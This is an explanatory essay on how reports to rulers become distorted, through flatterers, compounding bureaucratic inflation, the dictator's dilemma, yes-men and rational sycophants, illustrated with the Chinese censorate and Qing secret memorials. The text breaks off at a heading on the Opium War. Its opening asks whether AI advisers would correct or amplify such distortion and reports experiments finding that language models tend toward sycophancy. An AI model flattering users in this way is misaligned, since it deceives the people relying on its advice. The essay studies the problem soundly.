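# Distorted information reaching rulers, and whether AI advisers would correct or amplify it

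## How reports to a ruler go wrong

Most of a ruler's decisions concern things the ruler has never seen, such as a harvest in a distant province, the readiness of an army or the mood of a city. News of these things reaches the ruler through a reporting chain, the series of people and offices that pass it along. Nearly everyone in the chain owes the ruler a post or an income, and sometimes their life, and many of them are reporting on their own work. Historians have traced famines, lost wars and fallen regimes in part to reports that officials falsified, softened or held back, and to true reports that rulers refused to believe. Economists and political scientists have modeled why this keeps happening.

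Governments can now consult language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and give advice in ordinary prose. A language model has no career to protect, but its answers depend on its training and on the material its users supply. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) collects experiments showing that these answers tend toward sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true). Whether such an adviser would correct the distortion or add to it depends on where in the chain of reports the distortion arises, a question people considered long before AI existed.

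### Machiavelli on flatterers

Chapter 23 of *The Prince*, the handbook for rulers that the Florentine diplomat Niccolò Machiavelli wrote around 1513, is about flattery. He thought courts were full of flatterers because people are so pleased with their own affairs and so easily deceived about them. A prince can discourage flattery by letting everyone know that the truth doesn't offend him, but he soon loses respect if anyone may correct him.

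Machiavelli recommends a "third course", in which the prince chooses a few wise men and allows only them to speak the truth to him, and only about what he asks. He must ask them about everything, listen patiently, and show each of them that speaking more frankly earns more favour. If he learns that one of them has kept the truth from him, he should show his anger. He should then make his own decision and keep to it. Machiavelli warns against the example of the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian I, who told nobody his plans and sought no opinions on them. When he began to carry out his plans, they became known, the people around him objected, and he gave way, so nobody could rely on his decisions.

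This advice is sensible but flawed. To punish a counsellor for hiding the truth, a prince must learn it some other way, but Machiavelli has just told him to listen to no one else. A counsellor who speaks only when asked also cannot warn of dangers the prince never thought to ask about. Machiavelli seems partly aware of these problems. He expects counsellors to look after their own interests, and he concedes near the end of the chapter that "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice", which means the remedy works best for wise princes, who need it least.

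### Four points of failure

Reports can go wrong well before anyone flatters the ruler. In a measurement failure, someone at the source records the event wrongly or counts the wrong thing. If a harvest fails in a distant province, for example, the village clerk may weigh the grain wet or count sown fields instead of full sacks, and then no correct figure exists anywhere.

In a transmission failure, officials alter or suppress a true record as it moves up the ranks. For example, a district chief who promised a large harvest may replace a clerk's accurate figure with a higher one. In a selection failure, accurate reports exist near the top, but those who brief the ruler choose a misleading subset. A minister with thirty provincial reports might present only the six favorable ones, leaving the ruler deceived even though each report is accurate. In a reception failure, accurate information reaches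 the ruler, who disbelieves it, ignores it or punishes whoever delivers it. The ruler might dismiss a bad report as defeatism and replace the minister who brought it.

These failures need different remedies because they differ in who still has the truth. When the clerk has miscounted, honest officials above him can't fix the error, and somebody has to count again. When the district chief has changed the number, the correct one is still in a village ledger, and the ruler can get it through an independent channel, meaning a source that does not pass through the officials whose performance it describes. When a minister chooses which reports to pass on, the ones he leaves out have already reached his office. If the ruler has read the truth and rejected it, a second messenger with the same news helps little.

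That last kind of failure can happen without anyone lying. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models people whose present comfort depends on how the future looks to them. Such people feel worse as soon as they accept bad news, so they have a motive to choose how they interpret public signals and which ones they remember. A whole leadership can come to deny a fact that every member has seen.

In practice, the failures also cause one another. When a ruler punishes an accurate report, district chiefs learn to write the next year's reports to please the ruler, so a reception failure at the top causes transmission failures at every level below.

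Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. A count of enemy dead may be a fair guide to how a battle is going until officers' careers depend on it, as they did in the Vietnam War. The officers then have a reason to raise the count whether or not they are winning.

### Small distortions across many ranks

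*The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), by the economist Gordon Tullock, and *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), by the economist Anthony Downs, both pointed out that small distortions at each level of a tall hierarchy can compound into a gross error at the top. If a report on the grain supply passes through six officials and each adds 10% to the figure he receives, a true figure of 100 becomes 110, then 121, 133, 146, 161 and finally 177. An increase of 10% hardly feels like fraud to the official who makes it, but the ruler ends up planning with 77% more grain than the country has.

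Omission compounds in the same way. If each of six ranks passes on a piece of bad news with probability 0.8, the news reaches the top with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A ruler who treats silence as good news is therefore making a serious mistake. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 20% chance of trouble in a province and hears nothing from it. If every rank always passed on bad news, the silence would rule out trouble. With these six ranks, it lowers the chance only to about 16%.

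Superiors often discount the reports they receive, having once been subordinates themselves. Downs called this counter-biasing. To do it accurately, they need to know how much each rank inflates the figure. If a figure of 177 has passed through six ranks, a ruler who assumes that each added 5% will conclude that the true figure is 132, while one who assumes 20% will conclude that it is 59. Discounting also penalizes honest officials. If the ruler divides every provincial figure by 1.77, a truthful report of 100 becomes 56, and the governor who sent it looks like the worst in the country and will probably not report truthfully again.

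Removing ranks does more good. Cutting the chain from six ranks to two lowers the inflated figure to 121 and raises the chance that the bad news gets through from 26% to 64%. Adding a second six-rank chain would raise that chance from 26% to 46%, provided the two chains are independent.

That proviso matters a lot, and so does the assumption that each rank decides separately. Officials who fear the same ruler tend to stay silent on the same occasions. The news may then get through more than 26% of the time on average, but still fail to arrive when it is most unwelcome.

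### Fear and the dictator's dilemma

A ruler's power makes the distortion worse, and he cannot use that power to correct it. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending Nero every prize they had. Their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks had an ear for music.

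The dictator's dilemma, in its basic form, is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what subordinates and subjects think. Wintrobe further concluded from this that the more power a dictator has, the more reason he has to be afraid. That is a separate claim, and it is less obvious than it sounds, because a feared ruler knows less but also has a large secret police.

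*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines the two effects in one model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both see whether the public shows support, for example by cheering. A popular ruler is always cheered, while an unpopular one is cheered with probability *q*, which rises with repression because more people fake their support when dissent is punished more harshly. If the chance that the ruler is popular was *p* before the cheering, it is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) afterwards.

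Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws cheering crowds. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would draw cheers only one time in ten, a cheering crowd raises the probability that the ruler is popular to 87%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler would draw cheers nine times in ten, the same crowd raises it only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheering.

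Next the ruler must decide whether to mobilise the security forces, which is easier in a more repressive state. A ruler who holds back falls if the opposition mounts a challenge and the popularity turns out to be false. In the mild regime the ruler is safe, because the opposition also believes the cheers and stays at home. In a very harsh regime the ruler distrusts the cheers, mobilises easily and survives, though the threat may well not have existed. Rulers who were unlikely to be popular to begin with are in danger when repression is between these extremes, because they hold back, betting that their support is real, while the opposition bets that it is false and challenges them.

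Gehlbach and his co-authors interpret the fall of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu as a lost bet of this kind. In late 1989 he appeared on a balcony in Bucharest before a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. He was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

So Wintrobe's stronger claim holds over a middle range but fails at the extremes. The basic claim, that repression destroys information, is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence for it. Gehlbach and colleagues also show that partly free elections ease the dilemma, because winning an election that the ruler could have lost persuades the opposition in a way that a staged rally cannot. But a ruler who can use such elections may find it worthwhile to repress more.

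If a cabinet would approve a plan nine times in ten whatever its members thought of it, the ruler can't learn their opinion from their approval, just as he can't learn a crowd's opinion from its cheers if it would cheer regardless.

### Yes men without fear

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that the same behaviour can arise without terror, in an ordinary firm that relies on subjective evaluation, meaning a superior's opinion of the work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in the essay *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate, say, the cost of a bridge, and has a rough guess. A worker can produce a better estimate with effort, and the boss would like to pay for that effort. But these two estimates are the best information anyone will ever have about the true cost, so the boss can check the worker's estimate only against the boss's own guess, and pays the worker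 for coming close to it.

It is reasonable, up to a point, for a boss to check a worker's estimate of a bridge's cost against his own rough guess, since the two should be close if the worker was careful. But the worker then notices that he is rewarded just as well for finding out what the boss thinks, which probably takes less time than working out the cost.

A rational superior expects this and discounts for it, but discounting helps less than one might hope. Suppose a worker's honest estimate of a cost is 60 million, the boss believes it is 100 million, and the worker gives three-quarters of the weight to what he thinks the boss believes. If the worker knows the boss's view exactly, he reports 90 million, and a boss who knows the weights can work back to 60 million. But usually the worker has only a hint of the boss's view. If the hint suggests 92 million, he reports 84 million, and the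 same backward calculation gives 36 million, so misjudging the boss's view by 8 million produces an error of 24 million. A superior can also discount by far too little, as Mao Zedong did with the inflated grain reports of the Great Leap Forward.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because employees would stay honest even if they worked somewhat less hard. The wish to conform is also likely to centralise decisions. That is unfortunate for a government, because the centre depends most on reports.

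Other economists have disputed how general the result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, described "integrity contracts", under which the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. Conformity is therefore not inevitable, though it is harder to see who would enforce such a contract for a minister against a dictator. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that yes men are mainly found in government, because a firm that relies on them loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a ministry gets no such signal. Governments do seem to get feedback more slowly than firms, but they still get it from lost wars and empty granaries, after great harm has been done.

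Hanson himself objects that the model is unrealistic. In it, the boss should hide his guess until the last moment, because a worker who knows it has no reason to do any work, but real bosses with yes men make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they do this to show dominance, or because they have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. A ruler has no boss but still has generals, allies and a public to impress, and a divided council does not impress them.

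### Why rulers choose poor advisers

Dictators appoint their staff, while a firm's manager may have to work with whoever is already there. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue that rulers with ministries, councils and career experts at their disposal deliberately surround themselves with people who cannot warn them, for reasons that make sense at the time.

In their model, a ruler facing an opponent is either safe or vulnerable and does not know which. The ruler can choose a burdensome policy that gives protection in both cases, or an easier, risky one that is fine for a safe ruler but fatal for a vulnerable one. To find out which situation applies, the ruler appoints a deputy, whose competence is the probability of judging it correctly, from one half (a coin toss) to 1. A deputy who sees danger can report it and collect a wage, or can report that all is well,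 let the ruler fall, and collect a reward from the new regime. But the deputy may have misjudged the situation, and if the ruler was in fact safe, the ruler discovers the lie and punishes the deputy.

Competence makes a deputy more dangerous, because an able deputy can tell more reliably when the ruler is about to fall and will not be around to punish a betrayal. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely beforehand, the deputy's wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. By Egorov and Sonin's formula, a deputy who is right 60% of the time will betray the ruler only for a reward above 4.3, while one who is right 90% of the time will do it for anything above 1.6.

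How much of this risk rulers accept depends on what they expect to happen if they lose power. Those who have spared beaten rivals may hope for the same mercy and can risk a clever deputy, while those who have executed rivals can expect execution and settle for someone duller and safer. Repression therefore makes a challenge less likely next year but makes losing one more dangerous, which pushes the ruler to choose loyalty over competence. As deputies become less competent, policy gets worse. Egorov and Sonin call the end state an "informational bubble", and they stress that the disasters they have in mind came from inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, without any treason. Even a frank conversation with such deputies would not give the ruler the truth, because they are unlikely to have found it.

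Machiavelli's preference for several counsellors gets some support here, because with two deputies each has to guess whether the other will lie as well. That makes betrayal riskier and lets the ruler appoint abler people, though higher stakes still lower the deputies' quality. A second adviser does not always help, however. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased expert, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may do best to exclude the loyal adviser, because the expert then reports truthfully only when consulted alone. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the expert.

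The historical support for Egorov and Sonin's theory is suggestive at best. Their cases include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They chose these because they look like blunders, and they grant that one can find arguments that justified each decision beforehand. Another case they mention seems to count against the theory, because Francisco Franco brought able technocrats into the Spanish government in 1957–59, some two decades into his rule. But he did so after a steep fall in repression, as the model would predict.

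The cycle is not inevitable. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once, so leaders there often survived losing power. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov argues that China's habit of changing presidents about every ten years kept returning the cycle to its start, until Xi Jinping's government removed the term limit.

A ruler's own ability may also matter. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the threat of a coup comes from the deputy. In this model, weak rulers do without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, such as Stalin's lieutenant Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very capable ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can be comfortable with a very capable deputy. Machiavelli's closing point is similar, but the danger he describes is contempt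 rather than a coup.

### Rational sycophancy

Even a competent deputy who faces fair rewards and punishments may recommend a plan that he or she expects to do harm on average, because it will usually turn out well and earn the deputy credit. *Rational Sycophants and Catastrophic Risks* (Axelrod and Page, 2026) calls such a deputy a rational sycophant. Rational sycophancy requires a plan with a positive median and a negative mean, which means that most of the possible outcomes are good but the few bad ones are bad enough to outweigh them.

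Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of benefiting the country by 1 unit and a 10% chance of harming it by 20. On average the country gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the leader should reject the plan. But suppose an adviser who backs it gains 1 unit if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The adviser gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8 on average, and so recommends it warmly.

Surprisingly, the rewards and punishments here are equal in size. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) makes a more familiar argument about finance, that people who keep the gains from a risk while others bear the losses have an incentive to hide the danger in rare events, and that the cure is to expose them to the harm. Axelrod and Page's adviser already has something to lose, but far less than the country does.

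The leader could raise the penalty, but in this example it would have to exceed nine times the reward to deter advisers from backing the plan. A penalty that large for every failure would also make advisers too timid. They would reject a plan with an 80% chance of +1 and a 20% chance of −1, even though it is worth adopting.

The leader also cannot easily tell a wise adviser from a rational sycophant. Compare the bad plan with a sound one that has the same 90% chance of +1 but a 10% chance of −2, worth +0.7 on average. A wise adviser backs only the sound plan, while a rational sycophant backs both. Either plan gains 1 nine times in ten, so a success doesn't help the leader work out which plan it was. Five bad plans in a row will all succeed 59% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. An adviser who warns against them looks wrong nine times in ten. Even a catastrophe may not expose the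 sycophant, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was, and the adviser can blame bad luck. Axelrod and Page conclude that rational sycophants may gain influence over time, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

They apply the idea to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to stay with a flawed ignition switch. The model shows only that it may have been rational for advisers to support the decision in such cases. Finding out whether they privately expected harm would take archival evidence, and overconfident advisers would have left much the same evidence.

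Ford School's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) reports that the researchers' main remedy is to judge advisers on the depth and coherence of their advice instead of rewarding and punishing them by results. The researchers admit that this is difficult, since leaders can hardly help favouring people whose advice turned out well. They also recommend formal procedures that make everyone consider the worst case, and a culture that encourages advisers to be honest.

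The main remedy is open to the problem Prendergast describes. If the leader decides which advice was deep and coherent, the evaluation is subjective again, and the safest way for an adviser to seem coherent is to agree. The worst-case procedure is less exposed to this, at least when it requires the adviser to write down the −20 and its probability before anyone knows how the plan turned out. The adviser can still shade the number, but would have to lie in a signed document to leave the loss out altogether.

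## Remonstrance and secret reports in imperial China

Chinese emperors employed officials to write signed reports on what was going wrong. Most of them served in the censorate, an office that monitored the rest of the government and, despite its English name, had little to do with banning books. In *Heard on the Wind*, Guy (2021) traces the censors' Chinese title, *yushi*, to oracle bone inscriptions, which makes it one of the oldest political terms in China.

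Censors wrote to the emperor in memorials, the reports and petitions that officials sent to the throne. Their two tasks were impeachment (accusing other officials of wrongdoing) and remonstrance (formally criticising the ruler's own conduct or policy). For much of early imperial history separate officials did the two jobs, but by the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties the same men did both. They could accuse almost anyone. The Qing rulers were Manchus from the north-east, and in 1634, ten years before they took Beijing, their leader was already encouraging censors to report princes who drank too much or preyed on people.

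According to Guy's summary, Charles Hucker, the historian of the Ming censorial system, identified four traits of the office. Censors had high prestige. They wrote directly to the emperor, on any subject and with whatever evidence they saw fit. They were fairly young and of low rank, because a man further along in his career might love his position more than his principles. And they moved between the censorate and other posts, never becoming specialists.

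The first three traits make sense as ways to get bad news past officials who would soften it. The fourth seems more awkward, since a censor who expects to move to a ministry has to consider who runs it. Guy adds that no law protected censors from the kind of accusation they made against others. Emperors sometimes dismissed censors, although it was considered bad form.

### Han Fei on persuading a ruler

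Han Fei, a thinker from the ruling family of the small state of Han, explained in the third century BC why giving honest advice is dangerous. In his essay "The Difficulties of Persuasion", he argues that knowing the listener's mind is harder than knowing the truth or putting it well.

Han Fei tells of a rich man whose wall collapses in the rain. The man's son and an old neighbour both warn that thieves will get in. Thieves come that night, and the family admires the son for his foresight but suspects the neighbour of the theft. In another story, a duke who secretly plans to attack a neighbouring state asks his ministers which state he should attack. One of them names that state. The duke executes him so that the neighbouring state will feel safe, and then attacks it. The old man and the minister were both correct, but this didn't protect them. Han Fei compares the ruler to a dragon that a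 man can tame and even ride, provided he never touches the scales under its throat.

Goldin points out in *Introduction* that Han Fei's advice varied with his audience. He taught ministers to read the ruler's mind, but most of his chapters address kings. In those he tells the ruler to hide his likes and dislikes, because ministers who know them will shape their words to match. Hanson gave the same advice some 2,200 years later, when he objected to the economic model of yes men on the grounds that a boss should keep his guess to himself. Despite his skill, Han Fei died in a prison in the state of Qin after a rival at court sent him poison, according to the historian Sima Qian.

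### Wei Zheng and Emperor Taizong

Officials who wanted an emperor to listen usually reminded him of Taizong, who ruled the Tang empire from 626 to 649, and his critic Wei Zheng. Wei had served Taizong's elder brother, the crown prince, and had urged him to strike at Taizong first. But Taizong struck first, killed his brother and took the throne, and then made Wei a remonstrance official.

Early in his reign, Taizong approved a plan to draft boys under eighteen if they were big enough. Wei refused several times to sign the order. Taizong told him the big ones were grown men lying about their age. Wei replied that the emperor claimed to govern by good faith but was now assuming his subjects were dishonest. Taizong gave up the plan and rewarded him.

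It is hard to know how much of the story of Emperor Taizong and his minister Wei Zheng is true. The main collection of their conversations, Wu Jing's *Essentials of Government of the Zhenguan Era*, dates from the early eighth century, more than fifty years after both men had died, and Wu compiled it to instruct later emperors. The most popular story, in which Taizong hides a pet hawk in his robe and Wei talks for so long that it suffocates, comes from an eighth-century book of anecdotes. Taizong also had a motive for appearing to listen to criticism. He had killed two brothers and forced his father to abdicate, and having a famous critic at court made him look like a good ruler despite this.

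Wei also looked after his own reputation by showing copies of his criticisms to a court historian. Taizong found out after Wei died in 643. He was already suspicious because two men Wei had recommended were in disgrace, and he cancelled a marriage between his daughter and Wei's son and had the stone at Wei's grave knocked down. He had it put back up after a failed invasion of Korea, which he said Wei would have talked him out of. Even in the model case, the critic's only real protection was the emperor's good opinion, which Wei lost for a while.

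### The beatings of 1524 and Hai Rui's memorial

In 1521 the Zhengde emperor died without a son, and a thirteen-year-old cousin succeeded him as the Jiajing emperor. The senior ministers, led by Yang Tinghe, wanted the boy to become the adopted son of Zhengde's father, so that the throne would still pass from father to son. His dead father would then count as his uncle. The emperor refused, and the quarrel, known as the Great Rites dispute, went on for three years. In August 1524 more than 200 officials knelt wailing outside a palace gate and refused his order to leave. Guards arrested 134 of them. On the emperor's orders, guards beat about 180 officials in all, and at least sixteen died.

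These men, whom later admirers treated as martyrs, were not telling the emperor anything he didn't know, and it isn't clear that they were right. The few officials who sided with the emperor had respectable arguments from the ritual texts, and the man he was supposed to accept as his father had died two years before he was born. One of these supporters, Zhang Cong, passed the highest examination only in 1521 and was chief grand secretary by 1529.

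The emperor's information became less reliable afterwards. Any official could compare Zhang's career with what happened to the men at the gate, so the emperor had less reason to believe ministers who agreed with him.

Hai Rui, a middling official in the Ministry of Revenue, did speak up. By early 1566 the emperor had not held regular court audiences for more than twenty years and was spending much of his time on Daoist rites meant to prolong his life. Hai sent him a memorial saying that people had long thought him in the wrong and were punning on the name of his reign, Jiajing, to say that every household was cleaned out.

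According to the official *History of Ming*, the emperor threw the memorial to the floor and shouted to his attendants to catch Hai before he ran away. A eunuch told him that Hai would not run, since he had already bought a coffin and said goodbye to his family. The emperor picked the memorial up and read it again several times. He put Hai in prison but never confirmed the death sentence, and Hai went free when the emperor died in January 1567.

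Hai's memorial survives in his collected writings, so there is little doubt about what he wrote. The story of the coffin is less certain because it depends on a palace conversation reported in a history that scholars finished in 1739. Popular fiction turned Hai into a crime-solving judge, and in the 1960s Mao's allies attacked a play about him as a veiled defence of a minister whom Mao had dismissed. The better evidence indicates that the failure lay in how the emperor responded to the memorial. He received a frank and largely accurate account of his reign, read it repeatedly, and went on much as before.

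### A censorate that waited for signals

The Manchu founders of the Qing thought that censors accusing one another had helped to bring down the Ming, so they restricted censors' powers. Under the Qing code, a censor could accuse an official but not investigate him. The emperor decided how serious the charge was, whether anyone should investigate it, and what the punishment should be. If the charge proved false, the censor could be impeached.

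Guy shows how closely censors had to watch the emperor's mood. In 1679, just after removing one powerful minister, the Kangxi emperor scolded them for making vague charges based on hearsay. By 1687 he had begun to suspect another minister, the grand secretary Mingzhu, who was selling appointments. During a drought that summer, the emperor asked his officials what was wrong with the government. Most assured him that all was well. Dong Han, an unranked official who made observations at the imperial observatory, urged him to open the avenues for expressing opinion. Mingzhu answered the same afternoon that they had never been closed.

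In late autumn the emperor announced that censors could again base charges on hearsay. This left the law largely unchanged, but it told the censors that he wanted accusations. Early in 1688 a censor named Guo Xiu impeached the director of river works, and ten days later he impeached Mingzhu himself. Among other things, Guo alleged that Mingzhu controlled who became a censor and which censors handled which cases. If so, the emperor's independent source of information had been controlled by the man he most needed to hear about.

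Mingzhu's corruption was known at court. In one story, the emperor asked his calligraphy tutor, Gao Shiqi, why nobody had told him about it, and Gao replied, "Who wants to die?" Guy suspects some exaggeration here, and Gao had his own reasons to keep quiet, since Guo Xiu impeached him a year later for selling influence too. The emperor handled the charges against Mingzhu quietly, allowing no investigation or discussion, according to *Decisions*, a book chapter on the impeachments.

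### The secret palace memorial

By then the Kangxi emperor was also using a way to bypass his ministers that didn't depend on censors. In the ordinary system, an official put his seal of office on a routine memorial and sent it by the imperial post. It went to the Transmission Office, outside the Forbidden City, and then to translators and grand secretaries, so Mingzhu and his colleagues could know its contents before the emperor did. Academia Sinica's *Secret/Private Memorial* lists finance, food supply, thefts, murders and impeachments among the routine business.

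A palace memorial avoided all of these people. Elliott (2001), in *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty*, describes how it travelled:

1. The official wrote it himself, without a secretary, on paper folded like a concertina, and left off his seal.
2. He locked it in a tamper-proof wooden box, or glued and waxed it into an envelope, and gave it to a private courier, usually one of his own bondservants.
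3. The courier delivered it to the Chancery of Memorials, at the threshold of the inner palace.
4. The emperor read it and wrote his comments on it in red ink.
5. The annotated memorial went back to the sender, who could read the emperor's opinion in the emperor's own hand.

The secret route let an official name a colleague without the colleague finding out, and it let the emperor answer without binding himself. Beatrice Bartlett, a historian of the Qing inner court, points out that decisions made this way created no precedents. The secret route was no faster than the routine one, and before 1728 routine memorials from the provinces tended to arrive sooner.

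Only people chosen by the emperor could send him palace memorials. Historians such as Silas Wu used to date the first ones to 1693, when Li Xu and Cao Yin, two bondservants of the imperial household, added news of weather and prices to notes wishing the emperor good health. Elliott puts the beginning in the 1670s and 1680s, based on more than a hundred earlier memorials in Manchu. In 1679, for example, the emperor secretly asked a general in Mukden to find out whether there was gold or silver ore nearby. He sent his reply in a separate edict, explaining that he couldn't write on the general's memorial because it had no seal. Within a few months he was writing directly on such memorials.

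At first only a handful of Manchu officials wrote secret memorials. After 1693 bondservants and the emperor's sons joined them, and about ten years later ordinary Chinese officials did. "It is absolutely imperative that nobody should know about these memorials", the emperor warned. Late in life he used them to ask about his heir. The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential* relates that officials who no longer feared that others would report them sent in many accounts of the prince's misconduct. In 1708 the emperor disowned the prince, who could hardly answer charges he wasn't allowed to see. The emperor may have been unsure what to believe, since he reinstated the prince in 1709 and deposed him again in 1712.

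His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, turned the habit into a system. Two weeks after taking the throne in December 1722, he ordered officials to return all their annotated memorials to the palace at the end of each year. He also let many more people write, including provincial officials who served under the governors. About 10,000 palace memorials survive from Kangxi's long reign and about 33,000 from Yongzheng's thirteen years, or roughly seven a day. The new rule explains part of the difference, since officials had lost many of the earlier memorials. The memorials covered subjects from war and appointments to agriculture and education, according to the National Palace Museum in Taipei.

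An emperor could not answer seven confidential letters a day for long without help, so the Grand Council, a small group of advisers formed inside the palace around 1730, took over the work. Its clerks logged each day's memorials and edicts and noted how fast the military post had carried them, according to Harvard University's *Entry in the Grand Council Record Book*. They also made copies for the files. Councillors came to read memorials and propose replies, so by the later eighteenth century the channel that bypassed the regular bureaucracy had developed its own, though with far fewer ranks.

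### Checking one official against another

The system was most useful to the emperor when several people reported on the same place. The managers of the imperial textile works in Suzhou, Nanjing and Hangzhou reported on the same provinces as the governors but did not work for them. Reports regularly covered harvests and weather. In 1709 the Kangxi emperor wrote on a memorial from an official named Cisinu, telling him to include the current price of grain and wheat from then on. Under the Qianlong emperor (reigned 1736–1795), governors sent price lists every month.

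Grain prices were a clever thing to ask governors about because they were easy to check. A governor's claim that a poor harvest was fair was hard to disprove, but everyone who bought rice knew what it cost. A governor who lied about the price also had to repeat the lie every month. Suppose the price has risen by half and he reports no change. If there is a 30% chance each month that someone else will send the emperor the true price, the governor has a 70% chance of going undetected for one month, but only a 12% chance of going undetected for six. He can't easily arrange for other reports to match his, because he doesn't know who else is writing.

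This works only if the other writers have no reason to tell the same lie. They do have a reason when an entire province would suffer for admitting failure. In the First Opium War, officials used this channel to report victories that had not happened. The monthly price lists were weaker evidence than the textile managers' letters for a similar reason. County magistrates supplied the figures and their superiors compiled them, so the figures had already passed through the regular bureaucracy before anyone sealed them in a box.

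Secrecy also did not stop officials from flattering the emperor. In 1689, while the Kangxi emperor was touring the south, the grand secretary Isangga wrote to him from Beijing that the people of Shandong were elated by his visit and that even the roadside traders were doing better business. He reported that they were saying the emperor had surpassed Yao and Shun, the sage-kings of antiquity. The emperor wrote only "Acknowledged" in reply, in Elliott's translation.

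### The sorcery scare of 1768

In 1768 the system helped produce evidence of a crime that nobody had committed. A rumour spread south of the Yangtze that sorcerers were stealing people's souls, often by clipping a man's queue, the braid that the Manchus required Chinese men to wear as a sign of submission. In *Philip Kuhn*, Jenne (2024) retells the story from *Soulstealers*, the historian's 1990 study of the palace correspondence.

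Local officials tortured suspects until they confessed. When the cases reached the provincial level, officials there found the confessions full of contradictions, and accusers withdrew their lies. By summer, the bureaucracy had correctly decided that the soulstealing scare was a hoax, according to Jenne's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (The China Project, 2020), but officials had been slow to tell the emperor about any of it. Jenne blames the rules, under which an official could suffer for failing to report a crime but often had an interest in looking away.

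The Qianlong emperor found out anyway and was furious at the delay. Cutting off one's own queue was an act of rebellion, so he suspected sedition, though his officials considered the matter peasant superstition. He began writing to governors, demanding arrests and rebuking those who made none. The governor of Shandong, Funihan, sent him confessions in which beggars named master sorcerers in the south. Southern governors searched for these men but couldn't find them. Officials arrested dozens of people, many of them wandering monks and beggars, and obtained more names through torture.

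The provincial reports were not independent, because the emperor had told every governor what he expected to hear. Prendergast's worker has to guess his boss's opinion, but these governors had the emperor's in writing, in red ink. Still, when several provinces separately reported parts of the same plot, it must have looked like confirmation to the palace. The confessions added little, since suspects whose ankles were being crushed were likely to confess whether or not they were sorcerers.

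The emperor himself doubted this kind of testimony. He had the main prisoners sent to the capital, where his grand councillors questioned them again and found their stories not credible. He called off the hunt that autumn, after several of the accused had died or been maimed. He demoted Funihan, who had denied using torture, but he also punished officials for not reporting the scare promptly, although they had judged it better than he had.

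Kuhn thought that the emperor's real target was the bureaucracy. As *The Death of the Xiaoxian Empress* summarises the argument, the hunt let him disrupt his officials' comfortable routine with a show of arbitrary power. Kuhn may be right, but a genuine fear of revolt against the Manchus would also explain many of the same letters. In either case, better information from the provinces would not have helped much at the start, because the provincial officials had already reached the correct conclusion and the emperor thought them negligent for it.

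### Secret reports and open criticism

Secret reporting is often said to have weakened open criticism under the Qing, and this is partly true. Most censors lived in the capital and knew the provinces by hearsay, so an emperor with his own correspondents in the provinces needed the censors less. In 1723 the Yongzheng emperor also put the supervising secretaries under the control of the censorate. Under the Ming, these officials could send back an edict they thought mistaken, but after 1723 they rarely did.

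A secret critic also has no audience. If the Jiajing emperor had executed Hai Rui, everyone would have known why, and later historians would have called the emperor a tyrant. An emperor who receives the same criticism in a locked box can ignore it without harming his reputation, and no other official can support or correct it. The palace memorial was therefore better suited to reporting on a colleague than to remonstrance, for which it worked badly.

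But the timing doesn't fit the claim very well. The beatings of 1524 came a century and a half before the first palace memorials, and the Kangxi emperor was already silencing or encouraging censors as it suited him when only a few Manchus were sending him secret reports. Guy thinks Qing censors were quiet mainly because the dynasty had a horror of the factionalism of the late Ming. Secret reports probably did more to make censors dispensable than to frighten them.

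A case from 1726 suggests how limited the censors' role had become. Li Fu, a governor-general, had complained to the Yongzheng emperor about Tian Wenjing, the governor of Henan and one of the emperor's favourite correspondents. The censor Xie Jishi then openly impeached Tian on much the same grounds. The emperor took the similarity as evidence that the two men belonged to a faction, rather than as support for Li's complaint, and banished Xie to the army on the north-western frontier.

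## False victory reports in the First Opium War

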